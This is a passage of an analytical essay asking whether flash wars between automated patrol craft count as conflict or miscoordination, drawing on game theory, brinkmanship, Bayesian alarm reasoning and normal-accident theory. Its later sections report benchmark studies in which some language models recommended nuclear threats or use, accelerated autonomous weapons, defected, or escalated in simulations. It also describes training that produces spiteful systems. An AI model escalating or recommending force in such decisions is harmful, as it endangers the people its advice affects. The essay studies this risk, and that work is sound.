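In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state. No division of $100 gives both states $55, so any peaceful split leaves at least one with a reason to attack. If the first attacker wins only 65 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $45, and peace can hold only if each state gets between $45 and $55. Fearon thinks this milder case is the realistic one. Even in 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he finds none who thought it made peace impossible. First-strike advantages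 narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other disputes more dangerous.

Expected shifts in power create a related problem. If A will be much stronger next year, it can't commit now to not using that strength to demand more. B may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to build advanced AI to raise such fears, partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and two governments could draw opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

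Fearon also objects to the miscoordination reading. He says talking should easily solve a stag hunt, and finds it "farfetched" that two states would fail to do so if coordination were their only difficulty. Models in which small private doubts spread into general fear weaken this objection but don't remove it, because in the arms-race version talking beforehand helps when hawks are rare. If two states have talked and still keep their craft ready to fire within two seconds, they probably disagree about something besides how to coordinate.

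### Threats that leave something to chance

Fearon's states choose to fight, unlike the governments in the patrol example, but his account of signals applies to both. Any state can claim to be willing to fight, so a state that wants a rival to believe it has to do something that a less determined state would avoid. Actions that create a real danger of war, such as mobilising troops, can meet this condition. A government may therefore knowingly risk a war it doesn't want in order to get a better deal.

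Schelling had analysed this tactic decades earlier under the name "the threat that leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes more persuasive, because he no longer has to decide to drown anybody. Schelling's purest version is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war, and the owner cannot stop it until the rival gives in. The rival fears the wheel whether or not the owner is willing to start a war.

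Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, rather than the cliff edge people usually picture, where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump. The two rivals on the slope are roped together, and nobody knows exactly how likely the next step is to end in a fall.

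Patrol craft with automatic rules of reply resemble the black box, because each day they spend near the other side's craft brings another chance of accidental war. If A sends more of them forward during a dispute over fishing grounds, B can see that something might go wrong and that A can't fully prevent it. A therefore doesn't have to threaten a war that B knows A would hate to fight.

A simple calculation shows how much of this risk a state would accept. Suppose that a state gains 10 if its rival gives way, loses 990 in a disaster, and gets 0 by conceding. These are separate illustrative numbers from the base payoffs. If *r* is the chance of disaster and the rival otherwise gives way, standing firm is worth

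10(1 − *r*) − 990*r* = 10 − 1000*r*.

This is positive as long as *r* is below 1 per cent, so a state that cares only about its average result will accept any risk below that level. If the rival gives way only half the time and the dispute otherwise ends with no gain to anyone, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent.

A one per cent risk of disaster in each crisis accumulates. The chance of getting through ten such crises is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of disaster. After sixty-nine crises, the chance of disaster is about 50 per cent. Coming through a crisis unharmed is also poor evidence of safety. Schelling compares a state that does so with someone who survives one turn of Russian roulette and has learned little about whether the game is dangerous.

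The risk a government will accept depends on what it thinks it might lose. If the worst outcome is a skirmish between unmanned craft, with a loss of 90 instead of 990, the government will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent in each crisis. Over ten crises at that level, the chance of at least one skirmish is 65 per cent. Automation may therefore encourage brinkmanship by keeping sailors out of the first exchange. If a skirmish can contribute to a larger crisis, a government that counts only the lost craft will also take too much risk by its own standards.

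This calculation shows the conflict in the technical sense. Suppose the state that gives way loses whatever the other gains. A single owner of both states would then gain nothing from the crisis, since the 10 would only move from one state to the other, and would not accept any risk of both states losing 990. The state that stands firm accepts that risk because it keeps the 10 for itself, while its rival bears half the damage.

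Schelling points out that such a threat can exist without anyone realising it, as a by-product of alerts and precautions that a state takes for its own safety. For example, A might send its craft forward purely to protect its fishing boats, and B would still face a higher chance of an accident. In that case, it is harder to say that A accepted the risk of war to gain an advantage, though A may have benefited from the risk.

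### Speed as a prisoner's dilemma

Rivalry can also create the danger before any crisis begins, through the weapons states choose. If the payoff for striking alone is 1 instead of −1, the base payoffs become a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds, a state gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding. If the other side strikes, it gets −6 by striking and −10 by holding. Both states therefore strike and get −6 each, although each would have got 0 if both had held.

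Few governments seem to regard an unprovoked attack as profitable, so these payoffs are a doubtful description of the decision to shoot. They better describe the decision to field faster systems. Suppose each state can either require a human supervisor to approve every shot or let its craft fire on their own after two seconds.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: +1 |
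| **A automates** | A: +1, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

The numbers now stand for average results over several years. A state that automates alone gains a small advantage in every dispute, and the slower state could lose its fleet before its supervisors react. When both automate, neither has an advantage, and there is a 6 per cent chance of a flash war in which each would lose 100, so the average result for each is −6. Automating is better for each state whatever the other does.

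If a flash war then breaks out, neither government will have chosen war, but each will have accepted the 6 per cent risk in order to be fast, because being the slower side looked worse. Better sensors would lower the risk, but each government would still have the same reason to accept it.

The dilemma depends on how large the risk is. If two automated fleets had more than a 10 per cent chance of a flash war, a state facing an automated rival would lose more on average by joining the race than the 10 it loses by being slower. It would then do better to keep its supervisors. A well-founded fear of flash wars could therefore slow the race.

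Horowitz considers this possibility for nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where AI's dangers could make leaders more cautious about where they use it. He expects the choice to depend mainly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The more confident a state is that its forces would survive, the less likely it is to take dangerous shortcuts with AI. The table gives the same result for patrol craft. If the slower side would lose only 5, because most of its fleet would survive a fast attack, it would keep human approval even against an automated rival.

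Evidence that such a race is under way is thin. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition over AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. These are arguments about incentives, not evidence of what militaries have done. Horowitz says it is too early for an empirical assessment in the case of nuclear systems, and that militaries are often conservative about new technology. Britain, China, France and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about nuclear weapons. Admiral Cooper's remarks about the Iran war show that American forces value speed, but not that they are giving up human approval to get it.

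The loss from joining the race is clearer, since a state could lose the human judgment that catches false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a state that trusts AI warnings completely might remove such officers, or that those who remain might defer to the machine. A government that removed them because its rival was getting faster would be making the choice shown in the table.

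### Whether wars begin by accident

Some historians, most famously Geoffrey Blainey, deny that accidental wars exist. For *The Causes of War*, Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) cites his claim that "no wars are unintended", although their length and bloodiness often are, as is defeat. Blainey argues that governments go to war because they are optimistic about the results.

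Pottinger and Turpin apply this to China and the United States. In 1999 an American warplane mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died in both incidents and relations got much worse, but there was no serious prospect of war. They conclude that a mishap cannot cause a war, but it can give a government a pretext for one it already wants.

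They also suspect that China flies dangerously close to American aircraft because it expects the fear of accidental war to make Washington cut back its operations. This is close to Schelling's brinkmanship, except that in their view only Washington believes in the danger. If they are wrong about accidents, China is running a real risk to gain an advantage, as a state does in the 1 per cent calculation.

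The First World War is the usual counterexample, but historians still disagree about it. The political scientist Robert Jervis summarised the dispute in his introduction to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that mobilisation timetables overwhelmed the politicians. He argues that leaders could not have separated diplomacy from the approach to the brink, because the danger of war gave them a reason to compromise. He thinks this helps explain why Germany showed no real interest in a settlement until the very end. His critics Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker hold Germany much more responsible, and Copeland believes it preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia. None of these accounts treats the war as a simple accident.

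Jarausch's version, in *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), is closest to the argument about automated forces. He argues that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed an Austrian war on Serbia as a "calculated risk", knowing that it might bring in Russia and France. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize this reading by saying that the war was "inadvertent but was caused by witting risk-taking". Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, likewise holds that the decision-makers in every capital knew that their choices could widen the war. On this reading, Blainey is right that the leaders made deliberate choices, but they chose to risk a wider war.

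A good reply to Blainey is that it depends on what he means by intention, because every step toward a war can be deliberate although nobody chose the war as a whole. Schelling describes governments as imperfect systems for making decisions. In a crisis, the result may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, what somebody with delegated authority does, or whether a message gets through. *War Is in the Error Term* reaches a similar conclusion from within Fearon's theory. It argues that uncertainty explains why wars are possible, but that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

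Lindley and Schildkraut find that states that started wars won more than 70 per cent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945, which suggests that leaders often misjudge the wars they choose to start. That supports Schelling's view that governments are fallible, but misjudging a war is different from starting one by accident.

A more serious problem with applying Blainey's claim to flash wars is that the forces in his wars waited for people to make decisions. In 1999 and 2001, both governments had days to decide not to escalate a mishap. If the fighter and the spy plane that collided in 2001 had each been escorted by drones with orders to answer any attack, the drones might have started shooting before anyone in Beijing or Washington heard of the collision. The historical record is good evidence that governments rarely let an accident grow into a war when they have time to stop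 it, but it offers little guidance about the first sixty seconds of the patrol example, when they have no time.

### Whether any accident would fall outside the label

If accepting a risk of war is enough to make the war a conflict, the label could apply to almost any accident between states. Any two states with navies, even allies, accept some chance that their ships will collide. Hammond and colleagues' definition is already this broad, since it counts any harm that rivals could both have avoided. The argument from accepted risk was meant to show something more informative, that rivalry explains why the accident could happen. To show that, it needs a way to tell when rivalry is not the explanation.

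One possible test is whether the danger would remain if the two states could make any agreement and be sure that both would keep it. Rivals would still want armed forces, and those forces would still have accidents. Suppose that A and B run a 6 per cent risk of a flash war when their craft are set to reply in two seconds, and that under the best agreement the craft would wait for human approval and the risk would be 1 per cent. Five-sixths of the danger then comes from the states' failure to reach or trust an agreement. The remaining sixth would exist even with the agreement, so a war that came from it would be an accident that their rivalry did not cause.

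The two incidents between China and the United States give different results on this test. The American warplane that hit the embassy was taking part in a war against Yugoslavia, and no bargain between Washington and Beijing about their own disputes would have made its target list more accurate. The 2001 collision happened because the United States was spying on China and Chinese pilots flew close to the American plane. A credible agreement about surveillance flights, or just about keeping a distance, would have removed most of the danger.

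The test should also require that the government could have recognised the risk, since it can't accept a risk that it has no means of recognising. Altmann and Sauer point out that nobody can rehearse an encounter between two secret systems, which suggests that some flash wars would come from interactions that neither side had foreseen. But ignorance is a weaker excuse when the government knew that it could not test the encounter and deployed the craft anyway.

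By this test, the rules of reply were mostly to blame in the patrol example, and the flash of sunlight only a little. Jervis recalled that when he explained the prisoner's dilemma to new students, one would occasionally ask, "Who put the people in this situation?" Two governments put the craft in their situation at second 0, and they could have agreed on slower rules. If they failed to agree because each hoped to gain an advantage from being faster, or feared that the other would cheat, the war that followed was a conflict. If neither had thought to propose slower rules, that explanation fails, even though the craft would have fired the same thirty shots.

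## Why it may be a mixture, or neither

A flash war could be both if "conflict" names a kind of outcome and "miscoordination" names one way of reaching it. Clifton uses the words this way in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He defines costly conflict as any outcome that all the parties would exchange for some other possible outcome, and he lists miscoordination among its causes. On this usage, the patrol example could be a conflict caused by miscoordination.

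Unlike Hammond and colleagues, Clifton doesn't require the parties' interests to clash. By his definition, even the simulated drivers who blocked the emergency vehicle are in a costly conflict. He admits the definition doesn't pick out the worst cases.

### Six causes of costly conflict

Clifton's list of causes builds on Fearon's explanations for war. Clifton argues informally that the list covers every way parties who each maximise their own average payoff can end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another. The right-hand column applies each cause to A and B.

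| Cause | How it might look between A and B |
|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | A misjudges how willing B is to fight, and B has no safe way to show it. |
| Inability to commit | Both would accept slower craft, but neither can be sure that the other would keep its word. |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Both claim the same island and can neither split it nor settle the matter by chance. |
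| A bad equilibrium, although a good one exists | Each strikes because it rightly expects the other to strike. |
| Miscoordination | Each aims at an outcome that both could accept, but guesses wrongly what the other will do. |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | A doesn't offer a ceasefire because it thinks B might treat the offer more harshly than an attack. |

Fearon assumes that states will find a good equilibrium whenever one exists, so his explanations of war leave out miscoordination. That assumption helps explain why he thought it farfetched that two states would go to war over coordination alone. Clifton assumes only that each side does what it expects to be best for itself, and those expectations can be wrong.

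On this list, the right label changes during the patrol example. At second 2, A's craft strikes, as it would in the equilibrium where both sides strike, while B's craft is still holding fire, as it would in the peaceful equilibrium. A's software is wrong about B, so this is miscoordination. From second 4, both sides are striking and each is right about the other, which is a bad equilibrium. Clifton's example of a bad equilibrium is a stag hunt in which both hunters go after the smaller animal. He leaves such cases out of his main discussion because he thinks rational agents are unlikely to get stuck in them, but twenty-nine of the thirty shots in the patrol example are fired in the bad equilibrium.

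The patrol craft get stuck in the conflict because they have no way to leave it together. Clifton suggests that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or foresee where a conflict will lead. The craft are an extreme case because they can shoot within two seconds but can't propose a ceasefire.

DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, divide miscoordination further. In a pure coordination failure, both parties prefer the same outcome, as when two people want to meet in New York but haven't agreed where. In a bargaining problem, the parties prefer different outcomes, as in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. The patrol example is a pure coordination failure by this standard, because both states like peace best. Their disagreement about the lone strikes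 mattered under Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, but it doesn't matter here.

That result depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where a lone strike gains the striker 1, the cause would be that neither side can commit to not striking. If each side also lost 12 instead of 6 when both struck, the game would be Chicken, and a failure to coordinate would be a bargaining problem. An observer who saw only the thirty shots couldn't tell these cases apart.

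Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity on a larger scale in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They had a language model sort 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks by which of six standard games could describe them. The model classified 604 of the entries as involving several parties acting strategically, and matched each of these to three games on average. The instructions encouraged multiple matches, so the exact average is not very informative. But after the model had written the pairings up as detailed scenarios, two human readers who each sorted thirty of them agreed on the game in 26 cases. Much of the ambiguity therefore seems to come from short descriptions, such as "accidental escalation between automated military systems", that leave out what each party wants.

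### Disagreement over which deal is fair

Two governments, A and B, might agree that they need rules that make their systems respond more slowly and still fail to settle on a treaty. Suppose one treaty is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, another is worth 2 to each, and having no treaty is worth 0 to both. Both governments prefer either treaty to none, but A prefers the first and B the second.

Each choice can be defended on principle. The unequal treaty has the higher total, 5 against 4. The equal treaty gives the worse-off state more, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin between the treaties gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5. The product of these averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either treaty alone, and the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the bargain that maximises this product.

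Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs to show how parties can miss a deal without either being greedy. They call the problem normative disagreement, or disagreement about the principle for choosing among deals that would benefit everybody. Both labels fit such a failure. The governments have a common interest in some treaty, but they fail to pick the same one because they rank the treaties differently.

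Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning programs separately and then had them play together, much as the systems of two rival militaries would first meet after deployment. In games where only one outcome looked like cooperation, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable deals, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same standard of fairness and much worse with partners trained on a different one. Some programs punished partners for following a different standard, as if they had cheated.

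The researchers then built a more flexible program that checked, before punishing its partner, whether the partner might be following another fair principle. If so, the program chose again from its own list of acceptable principles. With this change, coordination failed only when the two lists had no principles in common.

A partner that accepts only one principle can exploit this flexibility, because a program that would accept either of two ends up with the partner's. A government therefore has some reason to build an inflexible program. The experiments also assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs, which is rarely true of armed rivals. If B can't tell whether A believes in the unequal treaty or just wants more, normative disagreement is harder to distinguish from ordinary bargaining.

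DiGiovanni and Clifton find that even good technology leaves some of this problem unsolved. They imagine devices that commit one side to cooperate and share its private information exactly when the other side's device would do the same. A good equilibrium then always exists, but there may be several, and the parties may aim at different ones, as the two governments did with their treaties.

### Separate labels for separate parts

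The patrol example involves several decisions that different people made months apart. The table separates these decisions by time and level. In the table, "miscoordination" has the looser sense that requires only a large common interest.

| | State | Commander | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fielding the craft** | Conflict, if each government automates because it fears being slower | Probably little say | Neither, since the craft has no aims |
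| **Writing the rules** | Conflict, if talks fail over terms; miscoordination, if each would accept slower rules and wrongly expects the other to refuse | Possible conflict with the commander's own government | Neither |
| **Seconds 0 to 60** | No decision | No time for one | A malfunction, then correct rule-following |
| **After second 60** | Depends on what leaders want once they know the facts | Miscoordination, if both sides want to stop and each waits for the other | Neither, unless the rules still let it fire |

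The commander's column shows that interests can differ within A as well as between A and B. Suppose A's government would rather lose a craft than start a war, but the officer in charge of the fleet has to answer for lost craft and expects to retire before any war. She may set the sensors to accept weak evidence of a launch. Some of the danger then comes from the difference within A, and an agreement with B would remove that part only if it also covered the officer's settings.

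Calling second 2 miscoordination means attributing the craft's false belief to the state. A's craft held that belief, if a software classification counts as one, while A's government believed nothing about B at that moment. It is reasonable to treat the shot as A's move, because A authorised the craft to fire on exactly this kind of evidence. But "miscoordination" then describes A's standing rule applied to a bad input, and the government chose that rule for reasons that may belong in a different row of the table.

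Dividing the event into parts also shows which remedies could address each one. A hotline between supervisors could help after second 60, but it can't affect a decision made two years earlier to buy faster craft. An arms-control treaty could affect that decision, though it would do little to help two supervisors who each want to stop but don't know how to tell each other.

### Why the blame may not divide into shares

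There may be no right way to divide a flash war into percentages, such as 70 per cent conflict and 30 per cent malfunction, because the causes multiply rather than add.

Suppose that over several years there is a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a 30 per cent chance that a craft strikes if there is one. To keep things simple, suppose also that any strike starts a flash war. The risk of war is then

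0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

Better sensors that halved the chance of a false alarm would cut the risk from 6 to 3 per cent, and so would slower rules that halved the chance of a strike after an alarm. A perfect sensor would reduce the risk to zero, as would a rule never to strike on an alarm. If a cause's share is the amount of risk that would disappear without it, the sensor's errors and the rule that allows a strike each account for the whole 6 per cent, and their shares add up to 200 per cent of the risk.

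The same reasoning limits the comparison with the best enforceable agreement. If an agreement would cut the risk from 6 to 1 per cent, it does not follow that the sensor causes only the remaining sixth, because a perfect sensor would have removed all of the risk.

One could adopt a convention such as the Shapley value, which game theorists sometimes use to divide credit. They remove the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average the drop in risk from removing each one. This gives the sensor and the rule half each. But suppose someone splits the chance of a strike into two parts, the chance that a rival craft is within range and the chance that the rules allow a shot. There are now three causes and each gets a third, so the sensor's share has fallen although nothing about the war has changed.

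It may be more useful to ask how one cause responds when another changes. Suppose A's government accepts a 6 per cent risk in exchange for speed. If its engineers halve the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent, the government can loosen the rules until a false alarm leads to a strike 60 per cent of the time, which returns the risk to 6 per cent. The better sensors would then have made A faster but no safer, and the level of danger would depend on the rivalry rather than the quality of the equipment. If the rules stayed the same, the risk would fall to 3 per cent, and it would make more sense to blame the equipment. Researchers with access to the rules could check which of these happens, but they could not check a percentage of blame.

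### Whether the machines have interests that count

The base payoffs belong to the states. If the machines had interests of their own, the game would have more players, and a flash war could be a conflict between machines even if their governments agreed about everything.

A patrol craft that follows a fixed rule has no interests. Language models are a harder case because they can assess situations that nobody described in advance, and different models respond differently to the same situation.

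Cobben and colleagues measured these differences by testing 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, each built on one of the six games. A model usually played against itself. Across all the games, the models reached the best combined outcome 61 per cent of the time.

| Game | Average rate of the best combined outcome | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% and 98% |
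| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Simple coordination | 80% | 50% and 92% |

One of the dilemmas resembles the choice between human approval and automation. A defence minister must choose whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits. The same two models were at 2 and 98 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, so the difference between them isn't limited to this scenario.

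The stag hunt figure is the most relevant to the patrol example. Models playing against copies of themselves missed the best outcome 43 per cent of the time, even though neither side in a stag hunt gains by breaking the peace and a model might seem to have good reason to trust its copy. With different models on each side, performance across the games fell by a further 6 percentage points on average.

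These dispositions change easily, however, which makes it hard to treat them as interests. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, the rate of best combined outcomes fell by about 11 points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, most models defected in the prisoner's dilemma, at an average rate of 91 per cent. Advice from a trusted mediator raised the overall rate of best combined outcomes by 31 points, but messages and contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

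In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question again. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. They put every prompt to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

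Nuclear recommendations ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

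Part of that inconsistency comes from the test itself, because the team shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. There was also no human comparison group, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Google's Gemini, gave the same answer in all five runs on 72 per cent of escalation prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

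The choice of state had a larger effect than the added sentences. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States, while sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. If so, the models' advice followed each state's presumed aims, as one would expect of an adviser with no stake of its own.

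*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier warned about the models of 2023. It used the simulation of eight nations that Hammond and colleagues list under conflict. In each of 14 turns, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tended to build up their forces, although disarmament was available and brought benefits in the simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions. One of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Some of the nations had conflicting goals from the start, and Rivera and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

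People can change such behaviour with little effort. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of the simulation with one small model. Lowering the randomness setting from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version, and a test of one model is weak evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict such systems are premature. But the results suggest that a disposition to escalate comes partly from settings that somebody chose or neglected.

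Training can create such dispositions too. Clifton worries that selecting AI systems for performance relative to their opponents will favour spite, a willingness to lose something to make the other side lose more. Suppose A trains its craft in simulated battles and scores them by A's payoff minus B's. On the base payoffs, a lone strike then scores −1 − (−10) = 9, peace and mutual striking both score 0, and holding while B strikes scores −9. Striking now scores higher whatever B does. A's government still prefers peace, but its craft now behave as if the situation were zero-sum.

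A war started by that craft would be hard to describe as a clash between the interests of A and B, because the failure would be between A's government and its own system. These experiments don't require us to model the machines as players with their own payoffs, though the results do give governments another reason to doubt what each other's systems will do.

### Accidents that need no motive

A flash war might count as neither miscoordination nor conflict, because some feedback loops run without anybody wanting anything. If two neighbours have burglar alarms that go off at the sound of another alarm, one false alarm will keep both ringing. Nobody would explain the noise as a disagreement between the neighbours. The patrol craft are in much the same position from second 4 onward.

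The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such events after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called them "normal accidents" because he thought some systems make them inevitable. Such systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that operators don't foresee or can't observe. They are also tightly coupled, which in Perrow's words means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". A small fault can then spread before anyone understands it.

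Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that many AI systems fit this description even better than nuclear plants. Machine-learning software is hard to inspect, and nobody can test it against every situation it will meet. Studies he cites found 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of ordinary commercial code. AI systems also act faster than nuclear plants, and Maas names flash wars as the extreme case.

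Adding safeguards may not solve the problem. Maas points out that a sensor that monitors another sensor can itself fail, and that people take more risks when they trust an automatic safety system. Near misses are also hard to recognise in opaque systems, so operators may get few warnings to learn from. A's software might have classified a hundred earlier flashes as "probably sunlight", each time with only slightly more evidence than it had at second 0, and A's engineers might never have noticed how close it came to firing.

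The 2003 incident in which an American missile battery shot down a British aircraft supports this view. Maas counts it as a normal accident. The two countries were allies, and the deaths resulted from an interaction between faulty identification equipment and operators who trusted their machine, not from a bargaining failure between London and Washington.

This seems to explain the false alarm and the mechanics of the exchange, but not why the two fleets had no slack between them. Both governments could have required some, for example by making each craft wait sixty seconds for a supervisor. Maas himself expects the incentives of the people who run AI systems to make normal accidents more likely, because safety competes with performance, and he thinks such risks can't be designed out without giving up many of the technology's benefits. He expects less danger where decisions take effect slowly,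 or where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and shares what they learn, but neither condition holds on a battlefield.

An article on AIhub argues that attributing a cascade of failures to "autonomous behavior" hides the human decisions about objectives, permissions and deployment that allowed the cascade.

But even if people chose the coupling, they may not have chosen it because of a rivalry. Three Mile Island's designers also accepted tight coupling, though the plant had a single operator and no enemy. The patrol craft differ in the reason for leaving out the pause. The loop can run without anyone having a motive for it, and a single owner of both fleets would add the pause as soon as she discovered it. But two rivals may both know about the loop and leave it alone, because whichever of them pauses first is exposed.

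"Neither" remains the best answer when nobody knew the systems were coupled. Two automated cyber-defence systems might respond to each other through a commercial network that both states use, although neither government considered the other's system when it approved its own. The governments would then be much like the neighbours with the alarms. "Neither" becomes less convincing the longer both governments know about the danger and leave the rules unchanged.

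## Whether misread signals are honest errors or products of rivalry

The misreading of a flash of sunlight that starts the patrol example looks like an honest error, since nobody arranged it and neither government gained from it. But A's craft also fired, and people who agree that the misreading was innocent can still disagree about why, depending on whether they think it would have led to a strike between two states that did not expect an attack. If it would have, faulty equipment explains the first shot well enough. Otherwise, the explanation also has to cover why A expected an attack.

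### How much an alarm proves

Suppose A's sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet readings. Such a sensor is rarely wrong, yet most of its alarms may be false. What an alarm proves depends on the prior, which is the chance of an attack that A would have assumed before the sensor reported anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. If the prior is *q*, the chance that an alarm is real is

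0.999*q* / (0.999*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*)).

If the prior in calm times is one in a million, 1,000 out of a billion readings coincide with an attack, and the sensor catches 999 of them. It also gives about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms are real. In a crisis, the prior might be one in a hundred. Out of 100,000 readings, 1,000 then coincide with an attack, and the sensor again catches 999, but it gives only 99 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are real.

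On the base payoffs, a state should hold only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other side is holding. It should therefore hold after an alarm in calm times but strike after the same alarm in a crisis, when it is less sure that the other side is holding.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | Better choice on the base payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | Hold |
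| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | Hold |
| 1 in 4,000 | 20% | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Strike |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Strike |

A does not have to think an attack likely for an alarm to tip it into firing. One chance in a thousand is enough.

A better sensor doesn't stop A from firing on false alarms, and at some levels of tension it causes A to do so. Suppose the prior probability of attack is 1 in 20,000 and engineers cut false alarms to a tenth of their former rate. An alarm from the old sensor would have meant a 5 per cent chance of attack, and A would have held fire. An alarm from the new one means a 33 per cent chance, so A fires at every alarm, including the false ones.

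A second sensor of a different kind helps more. If it is equally accurate and detects no attack, the chance of attack in the crisis falls from 91 per cent back to 1 per cent, because the two readings cancel out. But the second sensor has to fail for different reasons than the first, since two cameras facing the same sun would probably make the same mistake.

On this arithmetic, states that did not expect an attack would have held back, at least if they reasoned carefully and faced a single alarm. This favours the view that rivalry matters, but it doesn't establish that A and B want incompatible things. A may expect an attack because B has claimed its fishing grounds, or only because it thinks B is afraid of A. The arms-race models show that the second kind of fear can grow between states that both want peace, so a high prior probability of attack is compatible with either miscoordination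 or conflict.

The accuracy of the prior also matters. If one reading in a hundred really would come from an attack by B, most alarms are real, and an occasional mistaken shot comes with guarding against B. If B would never attack, every alarm is false whatever probability the formula gives, and A's worst mistake was its estimate of how likely B was to attack, made long before the flash.

The patrol craft fire at a threshold of evidence set by their engineers, without doing any of this reasoning themselves. That threshold has a prior probability of attack built into it. If the engineers set it for a crisis and nobody raises it afterwards, the craft will fire in calm times on alarms that are false 99.9 per cent of the time. Two states on good terms could then have a flash war because the threshold was still set for an earlier dispute.

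### Errors, ambiguous conduct and deception

Some misreadings come from the equipment, as in the sunlight case. Others come from behaviour that would confuse any observer. One of B's craft might swerve towards A's to avoid a fishing boat, and A's software might mistake the turn for an attack run, even though B would gladly explain it. Neither kind of mistake requires opposed interests, since two craft from the same fleet could misread each other in both ways. Deception does require opposed interests, because B has a reason to make an attack look harmless, or a bluff look like preparation for war, only if it hopes to gain at A's expense.

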